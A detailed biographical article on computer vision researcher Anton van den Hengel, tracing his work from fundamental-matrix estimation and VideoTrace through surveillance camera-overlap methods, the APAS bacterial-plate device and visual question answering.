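# Anton van den Hengel: computer vision researcher and founding director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning

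## From law to computer vision, 1988 to 2005

Anton van den Hengel is an Australian computer scientist who works on computer vision. He was the founding director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML), which opened at the University of Adelaide in 2018, and is now its Chief Scientist. His University of Adelaide staff page, *Prof Anton Van Den Hengel*, calls AIML Australia's largest machine learning research group.

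Computer vision is the field of getting computers to extract information, such as shapes, positions and objects, from images and video. Machine learning means building systems that learn a task from examples instead of following handwritten rules. Most computer vision today is machine learning, but when van den Hengel started it was mostly geometry and statistics. Much of it was parameter estimation, which means finding the numbers in a mathematical model that best fit noisy measurements. A familiar example is fitting a straight line to scattered points, where the parameters are the slope and intercept. His early papers are about harder versions of this problem.

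### Four degrees and a change of mind

Van den Hengel earned all his degrees at the University of Adelaide, which lists a Bachelor of Mathematical Science (1988–1991), a Bachelor of Laws (1989–1993), a master's degree in computer science (1993–1994) and a PhD in computer science (1995–2000).

Van den Hengel meant to use his law degree, and first took up computer science to help him become an intellectual property lawyer, according to *Anton van den Hengel’s journey from intellectual property law to computer vision*, a profile published by Amazon Science, part of a later employer. He had bought the suit and was ready for his first day in an entry-level job when he turned around and went back to the university. He said he was drawn by the chance to study computer vision, which he thought was going to have an enormous impact. This is his own account, given more than 25 years later.

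Computer vision was a very small field when he joined it. He told Amazon Science that "maybe 1000 people in the world" worked on it in the early 1990s, and that about 300 people, who all knew each other, attended a conference. His figure of 1000 is a guess. He also recalled that there were no digital cameras, so at least half of a typical paper explained how the researchers had taken their pictures. That is a slight exaggeration, since digital cameras were on sale by 1991, though they were rare and expensive.

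### Recovering a scene from a moving camera

His earliest listed paper dates from 1995, the year he began his PhD. He wrote it with Mike Brooks, who later helped found AIML, and Wojciech Chojnacki, both of Adelaide's computer science department. It dealt with shape from shading, the problem of working out a surface's shape from variations in its brightness, and the three ran their method on a CM-5, a parallel supercomputer. They continued to write together for more than ten years.

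Chojnacki also supervised van den Hengel's thesis, *Robust estimation of structure from motion in the uncalibrated case* (2000), which dealt with video from a moving camera. A single picture of a three-dimensional scene loses depth, but a series taken from different positions can restore some of it if one can work out how the camera moved. Researchers call this recovering structure from motion. "Uncalibrated" means that some of the camera's internal geometry, such as its focal length, is also unknown. The thesis used optical flow, the movement of points across the image from moment to moment. An existing equation related the flow to the camera's motion and internal settings, so in principle one could solve for both. Because flow measurements are noisy in practice, the thesis compared ways of estimating the equation's coefficients that would tolerate the noise. Part of this work had appeared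 two years earlier in *Robust techniques for the estimation of structure from motion in the uncalibrated case*, in which Brooks, Chojnacki and colleagues built on a method for calibrating a camera from its own unknown motion.

### The fundamental matrix

The group's best-known work of the period concerns a simpler set-up with just two photographs of one scene. Suppose a corner of a window appears at position m in one photograph and at m′ in the other. Each position is a pair of pixel coordinates with a 1 added at the end, so m = (x, y, 1)ᵀ. Then there is a 3 × 3 matrix F, the fundamental matrix, such that

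m′ᵀFm = 0

for every pair of matching points. The reason is geometric. A point in one photograph could have come from anywhere along a ray leaving that camera, and the other camera sees that ray as a line. The product Fm gives this line (the epipolar line), and the equation puts m′ on it. F holds the relative position of the two cameras and their internal geometry, and anyone who wants to rebuild the scene in three dimensions can start from it. It also has to satisfy det F = 0, because all the epipolar lines in a photograph meet at a single point.

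With perfect measurements, eight matches in general position would be enough to determine F, because its nine entries matter only up to a common scale. But real matches are off by a pixel or so, and with more than eight, no F satisfies every equation. One has to choose the F with the smallest error, and that choice depends on how one measures error.

The easy method, algebraic least squares, is to stack the nine entries of F into a vector θ of length 1 and minimise the sum of the squares of m′ᵀFm over all the matches. A standard matrix routine solves this in one step. But the method weights every match equally, however blurred the points are. m′ᵀFm also isn't a distance, so an error of one pixel changes it a lot in some parts of the image and hardly at all in others.

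### Weighting each point by its uncertainty

The remedy in Chojnacki, Brooks and colleagues, in *On the Fitting of Surfaces to Data with Covariances*, which appeared in November 2000 with van den Hengel as third author, was to attach to each point a covariance matrix Λ. For a point in an image this is a 2 × 2 table (padded here with zeros to match the extra 1) that describes how far the measurement is likely to stray, and in which direction. One can picture it as an ellipse around the point. On a straight edge the ellipse is long and thin, since a detector can easily slide along the edge but not across it. The cost to minimise then becomes

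J(F) = Σ (m′ᵀFm)² / (m′ᵀFΛFᵀm′ + mᵀFᵀΛ′Fm)

where the sum runs over the matches, and Λ and Λ′ belong to m and m′. The top of the fraction is the same squared failure as before. The bottom is, to a first approximation, the variance in m′ᵀFm that measurement error alone would produce. If two matches fail by the same amount but one has three times the expected error, it adds only a ninth as much to the total. Direction counts too: uncertainty along the epipolar line drops out, and only uncertainty across it makes a match cheaper to miss.

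Chojnacki and colleagues derived this cost from the principle of maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The exact version would involve estimating the true position of every point along with F, so they simplified it by treating the equation as linear near each point. They noted that for the fundamental matrix the resulting formula reduces to one that Zhang already favoured, and they did not present it as new, but they added a way to minimise it.

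That is awkward because F appears in both the numerator and the denominator. An older scheme due to Sampson fixes the denominator using the last estimate, solves the easy problem that remains, and repeats. Kenichi Kanatani had shown that this gives systematically biased answers and had proposed a correction called renormalisation. A general-purpose optimiser such as Levenberg–Marquardt also works, but it doesn't exploit the problem's special form.

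The Adelaide group went back to the calculus. Write Aᵢ for the matrix that makes θᵀAᵢθ the top of the i-th fraction, and Bᵢ for the one that makes θᵀBᵢθ the bottom. At a minimum the derivative of J is zero, which works out as

X_θ θ = 0, where X_θ = M_θ − N_θ,

M_θ = Σ Aᵢ / (θᵀBᵢθ), and N_θ = Σ Bᵢ (θᵀAᵢθ) / (θᵀBᵢθ)².

So the θ they wanted is a vector that its own matrix X_θ sends to zero. Their "fundamental numerical scheme" (FNS) looks for it as follows:

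1. Start with the algebraic least-squares estimate.
2. Compute X_θ from the current θ.
3. Find the eigenvalue of X_θ closest to zero, and take its eigenvector as the new θ. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretch.)
4. Stop if θ has hardly moved. Otherwise return to step 2.

Without N_θ, this is Sampson's scheme. N_θ accounts for how the denominators change with θ, and ignoring that change causes the bias.

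Chojnacki and colleagues proved that if the iteration converges, its limit θ satisfies X_θ θ = 0. The limit is an eigenvector of X_θ, and its eigenvalue must be zero because θᵀX_θ θ = 0 for any θ. They did not prove that the iteration always converges, and whether the limit is the global minimum still depends on a reasonably good starting estimate.

They tested FNS on simulated cameras, with 60 pairs of matching points, each shifted by a random error drawn from its own covariance. At every noise level from 1 to 10 pixels, they estimated F 2,000 times and measured how far the true points lay from the estimated epipolar lines. Sampson's scheme had errors up to 22 per cent larger than those of FNS, even when it had the covariances. Renormalisation and Levenberg–Marquardt had nearly the same accuracy as FNS. But FNS typically finished in four iterations and was significantly faster than Levenberg–Marquardt,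 so its advantage over the best existing methods was speed and simplicity more than accuracy. A one-step method that used the covariances did worse than FNS did without them.

These tests left out the condition det F = 0. From 2002 the group published a constrained version of the estimator, and later papers related FNS to a rival method, HEIV. According to the University of Adelaide page, the 2000 paper has 156 citations in Scopus, more than anything else he published up to 2005.

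### What the covariances are worth

All this assumes that the covariances are known. At the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2001, Brooks, Chojnacki and colleagues examined how accurate the covariances need to be in *What Value Covariance Information in Estimating Vision Parameters?* They compared algebraic least squares, FNS with the covariances, and FNS with the same round covariance for every point, which amounts to knowing nothing about the errors. The difference between the two FNS results measures how much the covariance information helps.

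With perfect covariances, FNS was more accurate than the same method without covariance information. The benefit grew as the errors varied more from point to point, and it grew faster when they differed in size than when the error ellipses became more elongated. The group then deliberately corrupted the covariances by multiplying the size, shape and angle of each ellipse by random factors. The error of FNS rose roughly linearly with the amount of corruption. FNS still did better with moderately wrong covariances than with none, but it did worse when they were badly wrong.

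At the same conference, Kanazawa and Kanatani (2001) raised a concern about simulations like these. Their paper, *Do We Really Have to Consider Covariance Matrices for Image Features?*, tested whether covariances computed from an image's grey levels reflect the real accuracy of its points. In the Japanese version of the study, they observed that simulations do show a benefit, but only because the experimenter generates the errors from the same covariances that the method then receives. Kanatani had written a paper with the Adelaide group the year before.

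One experiment by Brooks and colleagues bears on this. It used three pairs of real photographs (a grid, an office and a library), with between 70 and 90 matches in each. The group found the points with the Harris detector, a common tool for locating corners, which tends to place a corner slightly inside the true one. Its errors therefore run in the direction in which brightness changes fastest, but the standard formula for computing covariances from an image assumes that points are most accurate in that direction. The group corrected for this by turning the covariance ellipses by 90 degrees. On all three pairs, errors were lower with the turned ellipses than with no covariance information, and higher with the standard formula. Three pairs is a small sample, and since nobody knew the true positions, the group had to measure error on the same noisy points that had produced the estimate. Still,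 the result partly supports the objection, because it suggests that covariances help if they describe the errors of the particular detector, and the standard formula did not do so for the Harris detector.

Researchers are still working on this. According to *DAC* (2023), programs went back to assuming one constant covariance for all points after neural networks replaced earlier methods of finding them. The paper proposed computing a separate covariance for each point from the network's output. *RaCo* (2026) instead trains a network to predict covariances, using the discrepancies between matched points as the training signal. This answers Kanazawa and Kanatani more directly, because the network learns from the error itself. The differences between points can be large. In *MomentBA* (2026), the estimated variance for a typical edge point was 3.57 times as great in the worst direction as in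 the best, while for corners the ratio was close to 1.

### Chunhua Shen

By the time of the FNS paper, van den Hengel was supervising students. From 2003 to 2006 he co-supervised the PhD of Chunhua Shen, who became one of his most frequent co-authors. His dblp bibliography page lists six papers with Shen by the end of 2005, five of them also with Brooks, and shows that he and Shen were still co-authors in 2024.

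Shen worked on tracking, which means following an object through a video. Particle filters, one family of tracking methods, keep a cloud of guesses about where the object is, score each guess against the image, and place new guesses near the good ones. If the object moves suddenly, it can end up outside the cloud. In *Robust visual tracking in image sequences*, Shen (2006) proposed two better ways of placing the guesses, and combined cues such as colour and edges so that the tracker did not depend on a single one.

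The thesis also improved mean shift, a method that starts from a nearby position and moves towards the best match. Mean shift can stop at a false peak, a position that matches better than its surroundings but is not the best match overall. In 2005, Shen, Brooks and van den Hengel presented a way around this. They smoothed the match scores heavily at first to remove the smaller peaks, then restored the detail in stages as the search continued. In the experiments Shen reported, the tracker reliably found the object even from a distant starting point, where ordinary mean shift often stopped at a false peak.

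## The Australian Centre for Visual Technologies and its inventions, 2006 to 2017

Van den Hengel formed his own research group, the Australian Centre for Visual Technologies (ACVT), in 2006, according to his centre biography, which the University of Adelaide published in about 2011. According to the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML)'s *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the ACVT started with five people in 2007. The earlier date is probably right, because *Surveillance systems put the "eye" in intelligent* (2006), an October story in the university's newspaper, *Adelaidean*, is about the centre's researchers. The group had over 40 members by the time of the biography and over 80 in 2018, when it became the core of AIML.

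Van den Hengel became a professor in 2009. According to his centre biography, his research income was more than A$12 million over five years. Much of it came from the Australian Research Council, and three grants of over A$1 million each came from a South Australian government fund. The University of Adelaide (2010) announced a federal defence award for content-based image search, which finds pictures by what they show instead of by their captions. His industry collaborators included Google, Microsoft, the mining company BHP Billiton and Rising Sun Pictures, an Adelaide visual effects studio.

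### VideoTrace

Structure from motion, the subject of van den Hengel's thesis, produces a cloud of scattered points, but games and films need surfaces. In 2007, an artist who wanted a model of a real car still had to build most of it by hand. *VideoTrace*, presented that year, described a system that let the user trace the car on a few frames of ordinary video and calculated its three-dimensional shape. Van den Hengel's co-authors were Anthony Dick, Thorsten Thormählen and Ben Ward at Adelaide, and Philip Torr at Oxford Brookes University.

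Before the user draws anything, a program Thormählen wrote recovers the camera's path and a sparse set of 3D points. VideoTrace also divides every frame into superpixels, small patches of similar colour. Their borders tend to follow the edges of objects, so the software can pull a roughly drawn line onto the nearest strong border.

The user then outlines a flat face, such as a car door, and the software has to place it in space:

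1. It collects the 3D points that appear inside the outline.
2. It fits several possible planes to different subsets of those points, so that a few misplaced points cannot spoil every plane.
3. It combines the possible planes for all the faces into possible models, and measures how far each face lies from its points.
4. It projects the better models into the frames the user has drawn on, and compares the colours inside each face. A correctly placed face covers the same part of the car in every frame, so its colours should match.

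The colour test comes last because it takes the most computation. All this happens while the user works. When the user moves to another frame, the outline of the current model appears over the picture, and the user can drag any misplaced corner.

To model a curve, the user draws it in two frames. Each point on the first drawing has an epipolar line in the second frame, and the point's match is where that line crosses the second drawing. The line may cross several times, or not at all if something hides part of the curve, so the software chooses the best consistent set of matches for the whole curve at once. Another tool models the side of the car that the camera never filmed. The user marks a line of symmetry, and VideoTrace tries different mirror planes and keeps the one whose reflection best fits what the user has already modelled.

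VideoTrace has the weaknesses of structure from motion, which fails on completely flat scenes and with some camera movements. Van den Hengel and colleagues showed examples of finished models but reported no accuracy measurements or user trials, so the paper is better evidence that the method works than that beginners can use it.

A spin-out company, PunchCard Visual Technologies, took an exclusive licence. According to the University of Adelaide's *New company creates a world in 3D*, Google, Sony Pictures and Autodesk were trying the software, and van den Hengel's team was making a model of Amsterdam from footage shot from the air and a boat. The client wanted the model for a bid to add the city to the World Heritage list. Didier Elzinga, the head of Rising Sun Pictures, was one of PunchCard's directors.

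VideoTrace won a people's choice award from Innovic in 2009. In 2010 it won the research and development category of the South Australian iAwards, an information industry prize (University of Adelaide, *VideoTrace wins at iAwards*, 2010). Over 5,000 people had downloaded and used it by about 2011, according to the centre biography. It is unclear what happened to Punchcard after that.

### Finding cameras that overlap

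A guard following someone from one screen to the next has to know which cameras show neighbouring places. People can work this out by hand for a few cameras, but a network of 1,000 has almost 500,000 pairs, and cameras move and break. Most earlier methods looked for positive evidence, such as people who leave one view and soon appear in another. That takes a long time, because a departure and an arrival can easily coincide by chance.

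*Activity Topology Estimation for Large Networks of Cameras* (2006), by van den Hengel, Dick and Hill, describes a method that starts with every pair of camera views as a possible overlap and then rules pairs out. If someone is standing in one view while another is empty, the two cannot show the same spot. A single such moment is enough to rule out a pair, and these moments are common because most places are empty most of the time.

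The software divides each camera's picture into a grid of windows. It detects people by finding pixels that differ from the usual background, and takes the bottom edge of each moving shape as the position of the feet. It doesn't need to recognise or follow anyone. For each window i and time t, it records oᵢₜ = 1 if the window contains feet and 0 otherwise.

In practice two windows never cover exactly the same patch of floor. A person near the edge of one could be just outside the other, and the simple rule would then wrongly separate them. The remedy is a second record, pⱼₜ, which is 1 if window j or any of its neighbours is occupied. The software excludes the pair only if at some time

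oᵢₜ = 1 and pⱼₜ = 0,

that is, if someone is in window i and there is nobody in or around window j. A similar allowance in time deals with cameras whose clocks disagree slightly.

The detector may also miss a person who is in view, so van den Hengel and colleagues gave a less strict version of the rule as well. If the detector's miss rate is C, each contradiction is about C times as likely when the windows overlap as when they don't, so K contradictions multiply the evidence for overlap by Cᴷ. With a miss rate of 1 in 100, three contradictions reduce it to a millionth of its original value. This overstates the evidence against overlap if the errors are related. A person the detector misses in one frame is probably still there, and still hard to see, a thirtieth of a second later.

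The group tested the strict rule on 50 simulated cameras with 100 windows each. In 1,000 frames, people occupied windows 1,255 times. This excluded up to about a million of the roughly 25 million pairs of windows, and none of the exclusions was wrong. The simulation took foot positions directly from the simulated paths, so it didn't test the detector. A second test used 84 seconds of real video from four cameras and produced 252,105 exclusions. The group checked the exclusions for 20 randomly chosen windows by eye and found no mistakes. But people had entered only 156 of the 1,125 windows, and the method can't exclude a pair of windows if nobody enters either one.

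Later work focused on larger camera networks. In *Estimating Camera Overlap in Large and Growing Networks*, Detmold, van den Hengel and colleagues, who invented the exclusion method, claimed that it was then the only one that could estimate overlap for more than 100 cameras while the network was running, and that it had handled 1,000.

### Snap, the patents and the Pearcey award

Henry Detmold and van den Hengel founded Snap Network Surveillance to sell the technology. The company received A$500,000 from a university venture fund, according to the University of Adelaide's *Surveillance software solves security snag* (2009). Detmold, its chief technology officer, said operators could not remember how more than about 40 cameras related to one another. Snap's software learned these relationships automatically, so one operator could follow a person through the whole network.

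By about 2011, Snap had raised over A$3 million in venture capital and run a trial at a major international airport, according to the centre biography. *SNAP secures surveillance software distribution deal*, in Asia Pacific Security Magazine, reported that Pacific Communications had become its distributor for Australia and New Zealand. Will (2013) announced the US patent in *Surveillance patent granted*. The software was still on sale in 2019, when the University of Adelaide (2019) wrote that it worked with video systems from four manufacturers, including Honeywell.

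Snap sold its assets to another Australian company, SenSen Networks, in February 2021. SecurityInfoWatch's *Snap Surveillance acquired by SenSen Networks* (2021) put the price at A$1 million in equity. That was less than a third of the venture capital Snap had raised ten years earlier, so Snap was probably a poor investment. SenSen already had software for tracking people within a single camera's view, and planned to combine it with Snap's.

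Van den Hengel's biography from about 2011 lists seven patents and two start-ups, Snap and Punchcard. His current University of Adelaide staff page lists eight commercialised patents and five start-ups, without naming the companies.

The two early companies helped him win the 2010 South Australian Pearcey Award, given each year to someone in mid-career who is taking a risk and making a difference in the technology industry. The Pearcey Foundation's *2010 SA Award* (2010) is mostly about VideoTrace and also mentions Snap. It was the foundation's state award and made him a finalist for a new national one, although his university pages have since called it an award for innovation and an entrepreneur award.

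### The 2010 prize paper

In June 2010 van den Hengel and Anders Eriksson won the Best Paper prize at the IEEE Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the leading conferences in the field. According to the University of Adelaide, the conference had received almost 1,750 submissions. Like van den Hengel's earlier work, the winning paper dealt with parameter estimation. It addressed data in which some measurements are missing and a few are wildly wrong, problems that the covariances in his earlier work do not handle.

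Both happen when a program tracks points through a video. The positions form a table with a column for each point and two rows for each frame. Points that go out of sight leave gaps, and sometimes the tracker jumps to the wrong object. But the table has a lot of structure, because the way all the points move in the video depends on the same camera. Under a simplified model of the camera, every column is a mixture of the same four basic columns. The number of basic columns needed is called the rank, so this table has low rank.

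Low rank makes it possible to fill in missing numbers in a table. Suppose the rows of a small table are (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, ?). If the rank is 1, every row is a multiple of the first, so the missing number must be 9.

With real data no low-rank table fits exactly, so Eriksson and van den Hengel looked for the one with the smallest total error:

min ‖W ⊙ (Y − UV)‖₁ over U and V

Y is the table of measurements, with m rows and n columns. U has m rows and r columns, which are the basic columns, and V has r rows and n columns and holds the weights for combining them. Their product UV is therefore a complete table of rank at most r, and the user must choose r. W has a 1 wherever there is a measurement and a 0 wherever one is missing. ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so missing measurements add nothing to the error. ‖ ‖₁ means adding up the absolute values of all the entries.

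The usual choice would be to add up the squares of the errors. Suppose, for example, that a single number has to summarise the measurements 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10. The sum of squared errors is smallest at their mean, 2.8, which is not close to any of them. The sum of absolute errors is smallest at 1, because moving the estimate up slightly brings it closer to one measurement but further from four. If the 10 were 1,000, the least-squares estimate would be 200.8, but the estimate from absolute errors would still be 1.

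This protection has limits when U and V are both free. Outliers do little harm only when enough good measurements surround them. If the 4 in the small table became 40, the best rank-1 fit would change to match the 40 and get several good entries wrong.

The problem is hard because absolute values have corners, where they have no derivative, and because U and V are multiplied together. A common approach is to alternate repeatedly between finding the best V for a fixed U and the best U for that V. Each step is a linear program, a standard type of problem with fast solvers. But the alternation can be slow or get stuck, because each step optimizes one factor without accounting for how the best choice of the other would change.

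Eriksson and van den Hengel instead adapted a least-squares method due to Wiberg, which treats V as a function of U. For any U there is a best V, and the absolute-error fit has a helpful property: in each column it normally passes exactly through r of the measurements. (In the example above r is 1, and the fit passes through the value 1.) Those r measurements determine the column of V by ordinary equations, so one can calculate how V will move if U changes slightly. The algorithm is then roughly as follows:

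1. Start with a guess for U, and find the best V by linear programming.
2. Calculate how every error would change with U, including the effect of V's response.
3. Solve another linear program for the small change in U that should reduce the total error most.
4. Keep the change if the error really falls, and otherwise try a smaller one. Repeat until there is no more improvement.

The idea resembles the fundamental numerical scheme of 2000, which also improved on a simpler method by accounting for a dependence that method ignored. Both can end in a local minimum. Eriksson and van den Hengel tested their method on synthetic and real data and reported that it performed significantly better than competing methods. Two years later they published a longer version in a journal, *Efficient computation of robust weighted low-rank matrix approximations using the L₁ norm* (Eriksson and van den Hengel,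 2012).

### APAS and its FDA clearances

The ACVT also built a medical device, the Automated Plate Assessment System (APAS), with the Adelaide company LBT Innovations. To test for an infection, a laboratory spreads a sample on a plate of nutrient jelly, keeps it warm and looks for colonies of bacteria. APAS photographs the plate, finds and counts the colonies, and separates plates with growth from those without. Van den Hengel told Amazon Science that APAS does the "drudge work" of visual inspection, for which there are too few trained pathologists.

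In July and August 2015, a laboratory in New Mexico tested APAS on plates from 5,500 patients, and a panel of microbiologists read the same plates. According to LBT's annual report, as quoted by the University of Adelaide, APAS detected over 98 per cent of the samples with disease-causing bacteria. The quoted result doesn't include the rate of false alarms, which matters because APAS was meant to save people work.

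Accounts differ on what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did next. MPO's *Clever Culture Systems AG* (2016), a trade report, dates APAS's "510(k) clearance" to October 2016, and the 2018 annual report of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning also refers to a 510(k) approval. Jessup (2016), in *FDA Approves LBT's Automated Plate Assessment System*, called it a "510(k) de novo submission", which mixes up two procedures. Amazon Science dates the approval to 2019.

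Official records show separate decisions on two machines. Both belonged to Clever Culture Systems, which held the exclusive worldwide licence from LBT.

| Date | Machine | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2016 | APAS Compact, for urine samples | De Novo |
| 15 May 2019 | APAS Independence | 510(k) |

In a 510(k), a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo procedure is for a device that has no such equivalent and would otherwise automatically be placed in the most strictly regulated class. According to the Federal Register (2017), Clever Culture Systems made its De Novo request for the Compact on 24 December 2015, and the FDA put the device in class II, the middle class. According to the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (2019), the FDA then compared the Independence with the Compact.

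Van den Hengel's claim to a "first-in-class" device therefore fits the 2016 decision, and the 2019 date refers to the later machine. Neither decision was strictly an approval, which is the procedure for class III devices. As a condition of the clearance, the FDA's *Product Classification* requires a trained microbiologist to review every urine plate that the Compact marks as positive.

The Independence gained further clearance in October 2021 for plates that screen for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. Thermo Fisher's sales brochure *The APAS Independence instrument* is a case study of its use at Albany Med Center, a hospital in New York State. The brochure's praise for the machine's accuracy is weak evidence because it is marketing, but it does show that a working hospital laboratory has used an APAS machine.

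## Visual question answering and the founding of AIML, 2015 to early 2020

By 2015 deep learning was taking over computer vision. It relies on neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Researchers train a network by gradually changing those numbers until its output matches a large set of examples. Van den Hengel's group adopted deep learning too and became known for its work on visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image, where the system's designers do not know the question in advance. A user can ask what colour the hydrant is or what the long stick is for, whereas an object detector finds only the kinds of object its designers chose.

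Damien Teney and Qi Wu, researchers at the ACVT, did much of this work with him. General multimodal models, which handle text and images together, have since replaced their systems. These models answer such questions in full sentences and can discuss a picture at length, without being designed specifically for the task.

### How a VQA system worked

Most VQA systems of the period had the same basic design. Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, described a particularly successful one, on which van den Hengel was the last author. It answers a question in five steps:

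1. **Encode the question.** The program replaces each word with a list of 300 numbers, chosen so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. A recurrent network, which reads the words in order, condenses them into a single list of 512 numbers, q.
2. **Encode the image.** An object detector picks out up to 100 regions, about 60 in a typical picture, and describes each region i by a list of 2,048 numbers, vᵢ.
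3. **Choose where to look.** A small network compares q with each vᵢ and gives the region a weight αᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the sum v̂ = Σ αᵢvᵢ describes the image with the emphasis on the regions that matter for this question.
4. **Combine the two.** Further layers turn q and v̂ into lists of equal length, and the program multiplies them entry by entry.
5. **Score the candidate answers.** A last layer gives each of 3,129 possible answers a score between 0 and 1, and the highest score wins.

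The system could only give answers that appeared more than eight times in the training data. About 7 per cent of the training questions had no correct answer among these.

Ten people had answered each question in the dataset, and they often disagreed. An answer earned full marks if at least three of them had given it, and part marks if one or two had. Teney and colleagues trained the network to predict these marks for each candidate answer, whereas most earlier systems learned to pick a single right answer. Switching to the usual single-answer output lowered accuracy from 63.2 to 60.5 per cent. They found this and many similar details by trial and error, using more than 3,000 hours of graphics processor time.

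### The 2017 challenge

The system won the VQA Challenge at CVPR in July 2017. Teney led the team with Peter Anderson, a doctoral student at the Australian National University who was then an intern at Microsoft. The other members were van den Hengel, David Golub of Stanford, and Po-Sen Huang, Lei Zhang and Xiaodong He of Microsoft. The winning entry added up the scores of 30 copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point. Teney and colleagues reported these results on the standard test questions:

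| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 26.0 |
| A network that receives only the question | 44.3 |
| The winning system with a plain grid in place of object regions | 66.7 |
| The best competing entry listed | 68.1 |
| The winning system | 70.3 |

According to the challenge rules (VQA, 2017), the organisers chose the winner using a separate set of questions, so 70.3 per cent is not quite the winning score.

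The Adelaide entry used object regions, whereas most earlier systems had divided the image into a uniform grid. With a grid, it would have fallen behind three of its rivals on these questions. The regions came from *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017), a paper by Anderson, Teney and others that van den Hengel did not co-write. The next year's winner, *Pythia v0.1* (2018), started from the same design.

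The university's accounts credit the win to different research centres. The Australian Centre for Visual Technologies' *We're number one in VQA 2.0* (2017) lists Teney and van den Hengel under the ACVT. An almost identical University of Adelaide notice, also titled *We're number one in VQA 2.0* (2017), lists them under AIML, which did not exist in July 2017. AIML's annual report for 2018 also includes the win among its competition results.

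Teney and colleagues warned against reading too much into the score. The dataset paired each question with two images that had different answers, to discourage guessing. Their system answered correctly for both images in only about 35 per cent of these pairs, which they considered a fairer measure of progress. Word order also had little effect. When they averaged the lists of numbers representing the words instead of processing them in sequence, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, less than it should have if the system understood the questions.

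### Looking up facts

Such a network learns only what its training examples contain. It can learn to recognise a cat without learning that cats climb trees. *FVQA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) had argued that no training set could be large enough to cover such background knowledge. Wang and Wu, with van den Hengel, Chunhua Shen and Anthony Dick, built a system that looked it up instead.

Its facts are triples such as (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees). They came from three public databases: DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, ConceptNet, which holds common-sense knowledge, and WebChild, which has comparisons such as "trains are slower than planes". Suppose a picture shows a dog and a cat, and the question is which animal can climb trees:

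1. Image detectors list what is in the picture, here a dog and a cat.
2. A recurrent network sorts the question into one of 32 types. The type determines which relationship to look up (CapableOf) and whether the answer is the thing in the picture or the other half of the fact.
3. The program retrieves every CapableOf fact about the dog or the cat, such as that dogs play frisbee, cats chase rats and cats climb trees.
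4. It compares the question's keywords with each fact, dividing the number of words they share by the number of different words in both. "Climbing trees" fits best, so the answer is the cat.

Unlike an ordinary VQA network, the system can show the fact behind its answer and can give answers that did not appear in training. But its last step depends on matching words, and a question about which animal can get up a trunk would share none with the right fact. Wang and colleagues left a comparison based on meaning to later work.

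To test the system, 38 volunteers wrote 5,826 questions about 2,190 images. The system got 56.9 per cent right with its first answer, more than the standard VQA networks it was compared with. Sorting the questions was a weak point, as the network's first choice of question type was correct only 65 per cent of the time. The test was also easier than real use. Each volunteer chose a fact from the databases and then wrote a question that needed it, so the databases always contained the necessary fact.

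Other researchers adopted the questions as a benchmark and moved away from the fixed types. In 2018, Narasimhan and Schwing trained a network to retrieve the supporting fact directly, according to *Seeing is Knowing! Fact-based Visual Question Answering using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020).

### Following directions in a real building

Teney, Wu and van den Hengel also worked with Anderson on *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which tested whether a program could follow written directions through a building it had never been in. They presented it at CVPR in 2018. Another co-author was Ian Reid, an Adelaide professor and deputy director of the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision, a multi-university centre where van den Hengel led the vision and language project.

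The group first built a simulator from an existing collection of 10,800 panoramic photographs, taken about 2.25 metres apart in 90 buildings, including houses, offices and churches. A simulated robot, or agent, stands where one of the photographs was taken, turns its camera and jumps to a neighbouring position. The group used 3D scans to work out which jumps were possible, then checked them by hand for obstacles that scanners miss, such as windows and mirrors. Earlier simulators mostly used computer graphics, which repeated the same few mugs and pot plants.

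They then chose 7,189 routes averaging 10 metres in length, and paid online workers to write three sets of directions for each. This gave 21,567 instructions, averaging 29 words each. In one, the agent must go upstairs, past a piano and along a hallway to a set of moose antlers.

The group's own agent used the same components as a VQA system. One recurrent network encoded the directions, and a second used the current view and the last action to choose, at every step, whether to turn the camera, move forward or stop. The agent succeeded if it stopped within 3 metres of the goal.

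In unfamiliar buildings the agent succeeded 20.4 per cent of the time, compared with 86.4 per cent for people following the same kind of directions in the simulator and 13.2 per cent for an agent that set off in a random direction. Knowing when to stop was only a small part of the difficulty, because the agent's success rate would still have been only 26.6 per cent if it had always stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal. In separate validation tests it succeeded on 38.6 per cent of new routes through the buildings it had trained in but 21.8 per cent of routes in new buildings, so it had apparently learned more about those particular buildings than about following directions.

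Anderson and colleagues pointed out that most of the homes were very tidy, often luxurious and almost empty of people, so a robot would have a harder time in an ordinary house.

The Australian Institute for Machine Learning later overstated the simulator's novelty by calling it the first to use a 3D image of a real house. The paper cites two others developed at about the same time, MINOS and Gibson, that also used scans of real buildings. Anderson and colleagues made the narrower claim that theirs was the first benchmark for following written directions in real buildings. By 2022 there was enough work on the task for a survey, *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Stefani and colleagues, 2022), which Wu co-wrote. Van den Hengel still works on the problem, and in 2026 he published a paper with Wu and others on using large language models to plan an agent's moves.

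### Goodhart's law

VQA systems had a similar weakness. The answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes", so a network can do well on them without using the image. An ordinary test doesn't reveal this, because the same answers are common in the test questions too. In 2018 other researchers released VQA-CP, a benchmark that rearranged an existing dataset so that answers common in training were rare in the test. This is an out-of-distribution test, meaning its data differ systematically from the training data. Researchers soon reported steady progress with methods designed for it.

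Teney, Kafle and colleagues argued in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that much of this progress was an illusion. They cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The makers of VQA-CP had sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, then put all the questions with the same type and answer into either the training set or the test set. As a result, answer frequencies in the test set were roughly the inverse of those in the training set. Anyone who knew this could raise a model's score by favouring answers that had been rare in training.

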